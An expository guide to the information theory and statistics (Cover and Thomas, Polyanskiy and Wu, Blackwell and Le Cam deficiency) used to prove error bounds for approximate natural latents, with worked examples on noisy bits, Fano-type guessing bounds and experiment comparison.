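# What to Read to Prove Error Bounds for Natural Latents: Cover and Thomas, Polyanskiy and Wu, Le Cam

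## What an error bound on a natural latent says

A latent is an unobserved variable that a probabilistic model of the world uses to explain the data. A latent is natural if it accounts for everything that two parts of the world have in common and can be worked out from either part alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and measuring either chunk reveals it. Given the temperature, the microscopic state of one chunk doesn't help predict the state of the other.

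In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use natural latents to study when agents with different concepts can be sure of understanding each other, whether the agents are people from different cultures or a human and an AI system. The proofs are short when the conditions hold exactly, but the conditions rarely do. Every useful theorem therefore needs an inequality that limits how wrong its conclusion can be when its assumptions are slightly wrong. Proving such inequalities takes information theory and some mathematical statistics.

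Three books cover most of what is needed. *Elements of Information Theory* by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas (second edition, 2006) is the standard first course in entropy and its inequalities. *Information Theory: From Coding to Learning* by Polyanskiy and Wu (Cambridge University Press, 2025), also available as a free 2023 draft titled *Information Theory*, covers the same foundations more generally and extends them to statistics and machine learning. *Asymptotic Methods in Statistical Decision Theory* by Lucien Le Cam (1986) is an advanced monograph about "experiments" and the "transitions" that turn one experiment into another. An experiment here is a set of possible distributions for the data, one for each of several rival theories.

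### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict two parts of the world, the observables X1 and X2. The agents assign the same probabilities to the observables but may use different variables to explain them.

Two different latents can fit the same distribution over two bits. Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 differ from it with probability 0.1. The pairs 00 and 11 then have probability 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 have 0.05 each. Alice thinks X2 is a copy of X1 with error probability 0.1, so her latent is X1. Bob thinks X1 and X2 are two readings of a hidden fair bit B. Each reading is wrong with probability about 0.0528, and the errors are independent. His readings disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.0528 × 0.9472, or 0.1. Alice and Bob therefore make the same forecasts of X1 and X2, and no amount of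 such data can settle which of them is right.

Alice and Bob nearly share a concept, since Alice's bit equals Bob's about 95% of the time, but the exact theory doesn't cover near agreement. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses to fully explain the dependence between the observables, only if hers is a natural latent. In the exact case, a latent Λ (capital lambda) is natural if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ and there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

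The two bits fail this test. The pair 00 can occur, so f1(0) = f2(0). The pair 01 can occur, so f1(0) = f2(1), and 11 gives f1(1) = f2(1). Both functions are therefore constant, and a constant cannot explain why the bits agree nine times in ten. The same argument would hold if the bits disagreed only once in a million trials, although anyone would want to say that they carry one shared piece of information. Noise that makes every combination possible, however rarely, rules out an exact natural latent between dependent observables, and real measurements nearly always have some such noise.

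### The measures of information

The fix is to measure how far a latent is from meeting each condition. This takes five quantities, and the opening chapters of Polyanskiy and Wu's book define all of them. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The numbers below are in bits.

- Entropy, H(X) = Σ P(x) log 1/P(x), is the uncertainty about X: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a constant.
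- Conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = Σ P(x,y) log 1/P(x|y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average after learning Y.
- KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log P(x)/Q(x), is the expected extra cost of coding data from P with a code built for Q.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = D(P(x,y) ‖ P(x)P(y)) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X.
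- Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It is not a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value. It is also infinite whenever Q assigns zero probability to an event that has positive probability under P. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares both distributions with their average.

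For the noisy copy, H(X2|X1) = 0.1 log 10 + 0.9 log(1/0.9), about 0.469 bits. X2 is a fair bit, with an entropy of 1 bit, so I(X1;X2) is about 0.531 bits. The KL formula gives the same figure. Under independence each pair of values would have probability 0.25, so the divergence is 0.9 log(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log(0.05/0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232. Polyanskiy and Wu use this pair of variables, with a general flipping probability δ, as their first worked example of conditional entropy.

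### The conditions and their errors

Mediation is the requirement that X1 and X2 be independent given Λ. Equivalently, the joint distribution factorizes as P(λ)P(x1|λ)P(x2|λ). When it does not quite do so, Wentworth and Lorell take as the error the KL divergence from the true distribution to the factorized one. Any joint distribution equals P(λ)P(x1,x2|λ), so the factor P(λ) cancels inside the logarithm:

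D = Σ P(x1,x2,λ) log [ P(x1,x2|λ) / (P(x1|λ)P(x2|λ)) ] = I(X1;X2|Λ).

For each fixed λ, the sum is the mutual information of X1 and X2 given Λ = λ, and averaging over λ gives the conditional mutual information. The error of mediation is thus the dependence between X1 and X2 that remains after conditioning on Λ.

Redundancy comes in two strengths, and the stochastic one requires that either observable alone give as much information about Λ as both together. For X1, the matching factorization is P(x1,x2)P(λ|x1). The factor P(x1,x2) cancels, leaving the average of log[P(λ|x1,x2)/P(λ|x1)], which is I(Λ;X2|X1). Swapping the observables gives the second error, I(Λ;X1|X2). Alfred and Jeremy's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* writes all three conditions as conditional mutual informations from the start, which makes it easier to apply textbook inequalities to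 them.

Deterministic redundancy is a stronger condition, requiring that each observable alone nearly determine Λ. Its errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). Wentworth and Lorell derive them by the same KL method, applied to a diagram in which X1 stands between two copies of Λ, where the expression simplifies to H(Λ|X1). A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small conditional entropy implies that some function of X1 equals Λ with high probability. It does for discrete variables. Let p be the probability of the most likely value of Λ given x1. The entropy of Λ given x1 is at least ln(1/p) nats, which is at least 1 − p. Averaging over x1 shows that guessing the most likely value is wrong with probability at most H(Λ|X1) in nats.

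One identity connects the two strengths:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The last term is the randomness in Λ that neither observable accounts for. It cannot be negative, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger. The converse is false, because adding an independent fair coin flip to Λ leaves the mediation and stochastic errors unchanged but raises both conditional entropies by one bit. It is much harder to determine whether the existence of a stochastic natural latent guarantees that some other, deterministic one exists with comparable errors, and several people worked on this question through 2025 and 2026.

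### The errors of a noisy copy

Two latents can be defined for any pair of observables: a constant and a copy of X1. The constant latent has no entropy, so all its redundancy errors are zero. Conditioning on a constant changes nothing, so its mediation error is the whole mutual information, 0.531 bits here. The copy latent sets Λ = X1, as Alice does. It mediates perfectly, because X1 has no uncertainty left once Λ is known, and X1 determines it exactly. X2 does not fully determine it, however, and the error is H(X1|X2) = 0.469 bits. The stochastic error I(Λ;X1|X2) has the same value, because a copy of X1 contains no noise of its own.

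Bob's hidden bit is a third case. It mediates exactly by construction. After one reading, 0.298 bits of uncertainty about it remain, and the other reading would remove 0.171 of those bits.

| Latent | Mediation | Stochastic redundancy, X1 alone | Stochastic redundancy, X2 alone | Deterministic redundancy, X1 alone | Deterministic redundancy, X2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
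| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Hidden bit B | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

Which latent is best depends on whether we compare the sum of the errors or the largest one. The copy has the smallest sum of the mediation error and the two deterministic errors (0.469, against 0.531 for the constant and 0.596 for the hidden bit), but the hidden bit has the smallest maximum (0.298). Under the stochastic conditions, the hidden bit is best by both measures, with a sum of 0.342. Papers in this field use both conventions, so it helps to check which one a theorem uses. Since there are three errors, their sum is at most three times the largest, so a bound proved with constant C for sums also holds for maxima with a constant of at most 3C.

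The error of Alice's latent also depends on the noise level. If the two bits disagree one time in a million, the copy's error falls to about 0.00002 bits, while the constant's rises to almost 1 bit. The approximate conditions therefore let us conclude that two nearly identical bits share a bit, which the exact conditions did not.

### What a good bound looks like

An error bound on a natural latent is an inequality with the error in the conclusion on the left and the errors in the assumptions on the right. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines a redundant latent, for example, the entropy of the redundant latent given the mediator is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is the larger of the two deterministic redundancy errors.

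In Alice and Bob's example, Bob's bit mediates with no error and Alice's is redundant to within 0.469 bits, so the theorem bounds the entropy of her bit given his, H(X1|B), by 0.938 bits. This bound is nearly useless, since a bit never has more than 1 bit of entropy. The actual value is 0.298 bits. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. Given B, X2 adds no information about X1, so H(X1|B) = H(X1|B,X2), which is at most H(X1|X2), or 0.469 bits.

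The same theorem is much more informative when the noise is small. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and two batches of 1,000 flips. The median of a batch is its majority side, and someone who sees only the other batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, someone who knows the true bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with 1 bit before seeing any flips or learning the bias.

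Ideally, the output error is at most C times the input errors, where C is a modest number such as 2 or 3 that does not depend on the distribution. Such a bound goes to zero when the input errors do, and it remains useful when applied repeatedly. For example, three steps that each triple the error turn 0.0001 into 0.0027. A square-root bound also goes to zero, but applying it three times turns 0.0001 into about 0.32.

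It is easy to prove a true bound with the wrong quantity on the right-hand side. Alfred and Jeremy note that some deterministic latent always has errors no larger than the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1), because the constant latent and the two copy latents are always available. A reader of their post replied with the example of two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. All three quantities equal k bits, but the shared half is an exact natural latent, so a bound in terms of those quantities can be arbitrarily loose.

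An error bound is also less useful if it grows with the size of the problem. Suppose the bound includes a term of ε times the logarithm of the number of outcomes. For a single bit, the logarithm is 1, so the term is only ε. A black-and-white image of a million pixels has 2 to the power of a million outcomes, so the logarithm is a million, and an ε of 0.001 gives an error term of 1,000 bits. Such a bound is useless for large, detailed observables, where people most want shared concepts.

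The number of observables can enter the bound in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. If each roll is a separate observable, the guarantee is poor because the proven error scales with the number of observables. They instead group the first 500 rolls as X1 and the last 500 as X2. Each half still gives a good estimate of the bias, the halves are still independent given the bias, and the two-observable bound applies with its small constant.

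## The basic inequalities, 1948 to 2006, as Cover and Thomas teach them

Claude Shannon defined entropy and mutual information in 1948, in the paper that founded information theory, and worked out many of their simple properties. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler added KL divergence in 1951. Robert Fano derived his inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a seminar at MIT, and recorded it in a 1961 textbook. Cover and Thomas teach all of this in chapter 2 of *Elements of Information Theory* (2006), in about thirty pages plus exercises. They call KL divergence "relative entropy". Section numbers below refer to the second edition, because the numbering changed after the 1991 first edition.

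### Chain rules

A joint probability factors as p(x,y) = p(x)p(y|x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives the chain rule for entropy (section 2.2):

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X).

The rule still holds if every term is also conditional on a third variable. Mutual information is a difference of entropies, so it has a chain rule too (section 2.5):

I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

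Applying the same algebra to log P/Q gives a chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence between two joint distributions of X and Y equals the divergence between their distributions of X, plus the divergence between their conditional distributions of Y given X, averaged over X drawn from the first joint distribution.

These are equalities, so a proof loses nothing by using them. The standard trick is to expand one quantity in two different orders. For a latent, expanding I(X1;X2,Λ) both ways gives

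I(X1;X2) + I(X1;Λ|X2) = I(X1;Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

Here I(X1;Λ|X2) is a stochastic redundancy error and I(X1;X2|Λ) is the mediation error. The information that Λ carries about X1 therefore equals I(X1;X2), plus the redundancy error, minus the mediation error. For Bob's hidden bit that is 0.531 + 0.171 − 0, or 0.702 bits, which equals one bit minus the 0.298 bits of uncertainty that remain after one reading. Any Λ for which both errors are small must carry almost exactly I(X1;X2) bits about X1.

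### Non-negativity, and a first theorem

A convex function is one whose graph lies below its chords. Jensen's inequality is that E f(X) ≥ f(E X) for any convex f, and the inequality reverses for a concave function such as the logarithm. Applied to the ratio Q/P, it shows in one line that KL divergence cannot be negative (section 2.6):

−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log Q(x)/P(x) ≤ log Σ P(x) · Q(x)/P(x) = log Σ Q(x) ≤ log 1 = 0.

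The sums run over the x with P(x) > 0. Mutual information is a KL divergence, and conditional mutual information is an average of KL divergences, so neither can be negative. Hence H(X|Y) ≤ H(X), which means that, on average, learning Y never increases uncertainty about X.

Chain rules and non-negativity are already enough to prove Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines a redundant latent. Let M be the mediator and R the redundant latent. Start with

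H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|X1,M).

The last term is at most H(R|X1). For the other one, adding X2 next to R can only increase the information, so

I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(R,X2;X1|M) = I(X1;X2|M) + I(R;X1|X2,M).

The final term here is at most H(R|X2), because nothing can reveal more about R than the uncertainty that was there. Adding up,

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).

This is the ε_med + 2ε_red bound with the two redundancy errors kept separate, which makes it tighter when they are unequal. Alice's bit is an exact copy of X1, so H(R|X1) = 0 and the bound on the entropy of her bit given Bob's drops from 0.938 to 0.469 bits.

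Conditioning on Y cannot increase the entropy of X on average, but a particular value of Y can. In an example from Cover and Thomas, H(X) is 0.544 bits. Three quarters of the time Y reveals X completely, and the rest of the time it leaves X a fair coin flip, with one bit of uncertainty. The average falls to 0.25 bits, but an observer who sees the less likely value of Y is less certain about X than before. Likewise, a latent with a small average error can be a poor explanation of some rare outcomes.

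Conditioning can raise mutual information, even though it never raises entropy, and overlooking this is the other mistake. Let X and Y be independent fair bits and let Z = X + Y. Then I(X;Y) = 0, but I(X;Y|Z) is half a bit, because when the sum is 1 each bit determines the other. So adding detail to a latent can increase its mediation error. Here, replacing a constant latent with Z raises the error from zero to half a bit.

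### The log-sum inequality and convexity

For non-negative numbers a_i and b_i with sums A and B, the log-sum inequality (section 2.7) is

Σ a_i log(a_i/b_i) ≥ A log(A/B).

The log sum inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, applied to the convex function t log t at the points t = a_i/b_i with weights b_i/B. If we merge several outcomes into one, the left side is their contribution to the KL divergence before merging and the right side is their contribution after, so merging never increases the divergence.

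Applying the inequality to two terms at a time, for each x, and then summing over x gives the joint convexity of KL divergence:

D(wP + (1−w)P′ ‖ wQ + (1−w)Q′) ≤ w·D(P‖Q) + (1−w)·D(P′‖Q′).

Here w is any weight between 0 and 1. If P and P′ are both fair coins, Q lands heads with probability 3/4, and Q′ lands tails with probability 3/4, then each divergence on the right is 0.2075 bits. With w = 1/2, both mixtures are fair coins, so the divergence on the left is zero.

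A mixture of factorized distributions usually doesn't factorize. For example, two flips of a coin with unknown bias are dependent, even though they are independent given the bias. So we can't directly use joint convexity to average a factorization's errors over a background variable and then drop that variable.

Section 2.7 also shows that, for a fixed input distribution, mutual information is a convex function of the channel. A latent is a channel from the observables to Λ, so the stochastic redundancy errors are convex in the choice of latent, but the mediation error is not. Suppose X1 and X2 are the same fair bit. The latent Λ = X1 mediates perfectly, and so does Λ = 1 − X1. If an unrecorded coin flip decides which rule to use, Λ is independent of both observables and the mediation error is 1 bit. Numerical searches for good latents are therefore likely to run into local minima.

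### Data processing

Three variables form a Markov chain X → Y → Z if Z depends on X only through Y, or equivalently if X and Z are independent given Y. Expand I(X;Y,Z) in both orders once more:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

In a Markov chain the last term is zero, and the second term on the left is never negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data processing inequality (section 2.8). No processing of Y, random or deterministic, can increase its information about X.

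Cover and Thomas state this only for exact Markov chains, but their proof also works for approximate ones. Instead of setting I(X;Z|Y) to zero, keep it:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

If the chain fails by ε, the conclusion fails by at most ε. Many natural-latent bounds come from taking the exact proof and keeping the terms that were zero there.

Problem 2.16 in the book uses this to show that if the middle variable of a Markov chain has only k possible values, the two ends share at most log k bits. If we keep the error term, a latent Λ with k values satisfies I(X1;X2) ≤ log k + I(X1;X2|Λ). Suppose two files share 10 random bits. A latent with eight values can carry at most 3 bits, so its mediation error is at least 7 bits.

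### Sufficient statistics

Statisticians had an idea close to the natural latent, the sufficient statistic, long before information theory. If data X come from a family of distributions indexed by an unknown parameter θ, and T(X) is a summary of the data, then θ → X → T(X) is a Markov chain, so I(θ;T(X)) ≤ I(θ;X). Cover and Thomas call T(X) sufficient if θ and X are independent given T(X), for every distribution on θ. Equivalently, I(θ;T(X)) = I(θ;X) for every distribution on θ, so the summary loses no information about θ (section 2.9).

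For n flips of a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient. Once we know there were k heads, all sequences with k heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so the order of the flips carries no further information about it. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. For normally distributed data with known variance and unknown mean, the sample mean is minimal. The mean of the odd-numbered samples and the mean of the even-numbered ones are together also sufficient, but they are not minimal, because they also keep the difference between the two means, which carries no information about the unknown mean.

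If we treat X2 as θ, a summary T(X1) with I(X1;X2|T(X1)) = 0 is both a mediator and a sufficient statistic for X2. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that every other mediator approximately determines a deterministic natural latent, which is the analogue of minimality for sufficient statistics.

The weak point in the analogy is the phrase "for every distribution on θ", because a natural latent is defined under one fixed distribution. This matters a lot when the conditions are approximate, since a small average loss under one prior can hide a complete failure on rare cases. Suppose θ is a bit that equals 1 one time in a million, and the data reveal it exactly. A constant summary then loses only 0.00002 bits of information, but it would lose a whole bit if both values of θ were equally likely.

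### Fano's inequality and its reverse

Deterministic redundancy requires H(Λ|X1) to be small. We want to conclude that someone who sees X1 can usually guess Λ. Fano's inequality (section 2.10) gives only the converse, an upper bound on H(Λ|X1) in terms of the probability of guessing wrong.

Suppose Λ has k possible values and a guess based on X1 is wrong with probability Pe. Someone who knows X1 can describe Λ in two steps: whether the guess is right, and, if not, which of the other k − 1 values is correct. The first step costs at most h(Pe) bits, where h is the entropy of a coin with that bias. The second costs at most log(k − 1) bits and is needed only a fraction Pe of the time. By the chain rule,

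H(Λ|X1) ≤ h(Pe) + Pe log(k − 1).

So if the conditional entropy is large, errors are unavoidable. Information theorists value Fano's inequality for this reason, and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, survey its use in proofs that no algorithm can do better than some limit. Cover and Thomas introduce the inequality by noting that a low error probability is possible "only if" the conditional entropy is small. Natural-latent work needs the other direction, that a low error probability is possible if the conditional entropy is small.

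In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the median of 1,000 coin flips has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left once the other batch is known. Fano's inequality shows that the best guess of the median is then wrong at least 0.67% of the time, but it does not rule out an error rate of 30%.

The reverse bound has a short proof. Let p again be the probability of the most likely value of Λ given x1. As in the previous section, the entropy of Λ given x1 is at least log 1/p, because no value is more likely than p. With the entropy in bits, this rearranges to

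p ≥ 2^(−H(Λ|X1=x1)).

The best guess is right with probability p. Average over x1 and use Jensen's inequality, since 2^(−t) is convex:

Pr(best guess is right) ≥ 2^(−H(Λ|X1)).

The best guess is therefore wrong with probability at most 1 − 2^(−H(Λ|X1)). For 0.058 bits that is about 3.9%.

Cover and Thomas nearly state the guessing bound. Their Lemma 2.10.1 shows that two independent draws from the same distribution agree with probability at least 2^(−H). That probability is Σ p(x)², which is never more than the largest p(x), so the largest p(x) is also at least 2^(−H), which gives the guessing bound. Santhi and Vardy drew this conclusion in 2006, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, with a longer proof of the lemma by induction.

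By an older bound, the best guess is wrong with probability at most H/2, with H again in bits. This bound is tighter when the entropy is below one bit. It is usually named after Hellman and Raviv, who published it in 1970, though *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) also credits Baladová, and Chu and Chueh. The proof has two cases. If p is at least 1/2, the entropy is at least h(p), and h lies above the straight line 2(1 − p). If p is below 1/2, the entropy is at least log 1/p, which is also more than 2(1 − p). In both cases the chance of error, 1 − p, is at most half the entropy, and averaging over x1 preserves this bound.

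The table compares these with the cruder bound from the previous section, which was simply the entropy in nats.

| H(Λ\|X1) in bits | Entropy in nats | 1 − 2^(−H) | H/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.278 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.773 | 0.938 | 2 |

The exponential bound is at most about 1.39 times the Hellman-Raviv bound when the conditional entropy is below one bit, and it is tighter above one bit. It never exceeds 1. It is exact for 16 equally likely values when there is no observation to guess from, since a guess is then wrong 15 times in 16.

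For small entropies, no general bound improves on H/2. Suppose X1 reveals a fair bit Λ except 5.8% of the time, when it shows only an error message. The entropy is 0.058 bits, and the best guess is wrong 2.9% of the time, which is exactly H/2. For larger entropies, Kovalevskij's bound is sharper. It is made of straight segments, the first of which is H/2. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) presents it alongside Fano's. In the coin-flip example, the true error rate is about 1.8% by a normal approximation, so H/2 is too high by a factor of less than two.

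This gives a sharper answer to the footnote in the 2024 post on deterministic natural latents. The function of X1 that picks the most likely value of Λ is wrong with probability at most H(Λ|X1)/2, however many values Λ has. If one person guesses Λ this way from X1 and another from X2, their guesses differ with probability at most (H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2))/2, so they will usually agree when both entropies are small.

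The answer requires Λ to be discrete. The post's example is the bias of a die "to reasonable precision", and the rounding matters because an exact real-valued bias would have infinite conditional entropy given any finite number of rolls.

Fano's inequality gives the opposite implication, from low error probability to low conditional entropy, but this implication is much weaker. Suppose X1 determines a million-pixel black-and-white image except one time in a thousand, when the image is random static. A guess based on X1 is right 99.9% of the time, but the conditional entropy of the image given X1 is about 1,000 bits. A proof that goes from entropy to error probability and back therefore ends with a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it is safer to work with entropies until the last line.

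### Which chapters to read

Proving natural-latent bounds requires chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas and a few sections from other chapters. A future communications engineer would sensibly read all ten chapters that they call the "essential vitamins" of the subject: 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 15. The table also gives the first-edition numbers, because Cover and Thomas moved several sections between editions and old copies are common.

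| Second edition | First edition | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1–2.8 | 2.1–2.8 | Definitions, chain rules, convexity, data processing |
| 2.9 | 2.10 | Sufficient statistics |
| 2.10 | 2.11 | Fano's inequality |
| 4.4 | 2.9 | KL divergence shrinks along a Markov chain |
| 8.5–8.6 | 9.5–9.6 | The same quantities for continuous variables |
| 11.7–11.8 | 12.7–12.8 | What a KL error means for someone with data |
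| 17.3 | 16.3 | Bounds on entropy and KL divergence |
| 17.6 | 16.5 | Average entropies of subsets of variables |

Section 4.4 contains the data processing inequality for KL divergence, but is easy to miss because its title is "Second Law of Thermodynamics". If two distributions go through the same random process, the divergence between them cannot grow. In Cover and Thomas's example, if Canada and England redistributed wealth by the same tax rules, their distributions of wealth would become more alike. The proof expands the divergence between two joint distributions in both orders, as before.

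Chapter 11, on statistics, gives KL errors a practical meaning. By the Chernoff-Stein lemma, if we test P1 against P2 on n independent samples and hold fixed the chance of wrongly rejecting P1, the chance of wrongly accepting it shrinks roughly like 2^(−nD(P1‖P2)). If P1 is the true distribution, P2 is its factorized approximation, and D(P1‖P2) is 0.001 bits, we need on the order of 10,000 samples to reduce the chance of mistaking the approximation for the true distribution to about one in a thousand. The chapter also contains the inequality between KL divergence and total variation that most authors call Pinsker's.

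Chapter 17 collects inequalities. Section 17.3 includes a bound on how much entropy can change when a distribution changes slightly. The bound contains the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it calls for the same caution as Fano's inequality. Section 17.6, which is relevant to latents over many observables, shows that the average entropy per variable, taken over all subsets of a given size, falls as the subsets get larger. Most of the rest of the chapter concerns sums of continuous variables and determinants of matrices.

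A reader with this purpose can skip the chapters on data compression (5), gambling (6), channel capacity (7), Gaussian channels (9), rate distortion (10), universal coding (13), network information theory (15) and portfolios (16). The index entry for "common information" points to chapter 15, where the term means a message intended for both receivers of a broadcast, which has little to do with shared concepts. Chapter 3, on typical sequences, is short and pleasant but optional. Maximum entropy (12) and Kolmogorov complexity (14) are interesting for other reasons.

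Problem 2.9 is the most useful exercise for this work. It shows that H(X|Y) + H(Y|X) behaves like a distance between variables if variables that determine each other count as equal. When two deterministic natural latents have errors that are all at most ε, applying the mediator theorem in each direction shows that each determines the other to within 3ε bits, so they are at most 6ε apart. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so errors add rather than multiply along a chain of such comparisons.

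The book's main weakness for this purpose is that Cover and Thomas define Markov chains and sufficient statistics exactly, so the reader has to add the error terms. Where they do allow small errors, they usually do so in the limit of long sequences. In lecture notes from 2016, Polyanskiy and Wu contrast this "typicality" approach with their own reliance on single-shot results, which, like bounds on natural latents, apply to one draw of the variables.

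Cover and Thomas also avoid measure theory almost entirely, which makes the book easier to read but leaves it without a general definition of a Markov kernel. KL divergence is nearly the only divergence they develop, so a reader who needs a symmetric and always finite one for a proof, such as Jensen-Shannon, has to look elsewhere.

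## Statistical experiments and approximate sufficiency, from Blackwell to Le Cam

Cover and Thomas define a sufficient statistic as a summary that loses no information about the unknown parameter. Natural latents need an approximate version, because an observable usually loses a little information. Statisticians developed one between 1949 and 1964, while studying when one source of data can replace another. They measured the loss by how much worse decisions become, rather than in bits.

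### Experiments and simulation

A statistical experiment is a family of distributions for the data, one for each possible value of an unknown parameter θ. Flipping a coin once is an experiment in which θ, the chance of heads, can be anything from 0 to 1. Flipping it twice is a second experiment with the same parameter. Neither experiment includes a prior distribution for θ.

Two experiments can share a parameter and still produce different kinds of data. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives an example from the textbook by Le Cam and Yang. A physicist who wants to estimate the half-life of carbon-14 can count the decays in two hours or record how long a million decays take.

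We can compare two experiments using a Markov kernel, a rule that turns each outcome of one experiment into a probability distribution over the outcomes of the other. The rule cannot depend on θ, because θ is unknown. We can simulate one flip from two by ignoring the second, but we cannot exactly simulate two flips from one. Given the number of heads in ten flips, we can simulate the whole sequence by putting the heads in random positions, which is another way to see that the number of heads is sufficient.

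### Blackwell's theorem

In 1949 Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman proposed comparing experiments by the decisions they support. A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a loss for each action at each value of θ. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with the second are also achievable with the first.

By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is more informative than another, meaning it serves every decision problem at least as well, exactly when a Markov kernel can simulate the second from the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that an experiment is more informative than any experiment it can simulate, because one can run the simulation and treat the simulated data as real. The converse is harder, and Blackwell's 1951 proof covered only parameters with two possible values. Sherman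 and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

This comparison leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose two sensors read a hidden fair bit. The noisy sensor always reports a value but is wrong 10% of the time. The patchy sensor is blank 30% of the time and otherwise right. The patchy sensor gives 0.7 bits of information and the noisy one only 0.531. But someone guessing the bit will be wrong 15% of the time with the patchy sensor and 10% of the time with the noisy one.

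Now suppose a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and declining to guess has a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is 0.03 with the patchy sensor and 0.1 with the noisy one. This reverses the ranking, so neither sensor can simulate the other. If the patchy sensor were blank only 20% of the time, it could simulate the noisy one by replacing each blank with a coin flip, which would make it wrong 10% of the time. Information theorists also use weaker orders, called "less noisy" and "more capable", that compare only mutual informations.

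Blackwell also gave a test in terms of beliefs. Suppose all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, so that each outcome of an experiment leads to a posterior distribution. The first experiment can simulate the second exactly when we can pair their outcomes so that, for each posterior of the second, the first's posteriors paired with it average to that posterior. The noisy sensor leaves an observer 90% confident. The patchy sensor with 20% blanks leaves the observer certain 80% of the time and 50% confident otherwise, which averages to 90%, so it can simulate the noisy sensor.

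### Deficiency

Lucien Le Cam's 1964 paper *Sufficiency and Approximate Sufficiency* replaced Blackwell's yes-or-no comparison with a number. Let P_θ and Q_θ be the distributions of the data in experiments E and F. The deficiency of E relative to F is

δ(E,F) = inf_K sup_θ TV(K P_θ, Q_θ).

Here K ranges over all Markov kernels, and K P_θ is the distribution of the simulated data. TV is total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The deficiency is the worst-case error of the best simulation. The Le Cam distance between E and F is the larger of δ(E,F) and δ(F,E).

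For the coin of unknown bias, the deficiency of one flip relative to two is 1/4. The best simulation reports two copies of the observed flip with probability 3/4, and otherwise reports one head and one tail in random order. If the coin always lands heads, the simulation is wrong a quarter of the time. If the coin is fair, the simulation produces mixed results a quarter of the time instead of half the time, so the error is again 1/4, and it is no larger for any other bias.

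No other rule has a smaller worst-case error. If a rule reports mixed results more than a quarter of the time after heads, its error exceeds 1/4 on the coin that always lands heads, and the same goes for tails. Any other rule reports mixed results at most a quarter of the time for the fair coin, which should produce them half the time, so its error there is at least 1/4. Two flips can simulate one exactly, so the Le Cam distance is also 1/4.

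The randomization criterion is the theorem that connects deficiency to decisions. Under this theorem, δ(E,F) ≤ ε exactly when, for every decision rule that uses F and every loss function with values between 0 and 1, some rule that uses E has an expected loss at most ε higher at every θ. Delatte (2022) states the theorem clearly, with its technical conditions, in *Le Cam's comparison of experiments*.

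In the easy half of the proof, we simulate F from E and apply F's rule to the simulated data. A total variation error of ε in the simulation changes the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by at most ε.

*On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a short argument for the other half when the sets are finite. The argument uses a game in which one player chooses a rule for E and the other chooses a loss function to make that rule perform as badly as possible. If there is a good enough rule for each loss function, the minimax theorem guarantees a single rule that is good enough for all of them. When the task is to reproduce the outcome of F, that single rule is the kernel we wanted.

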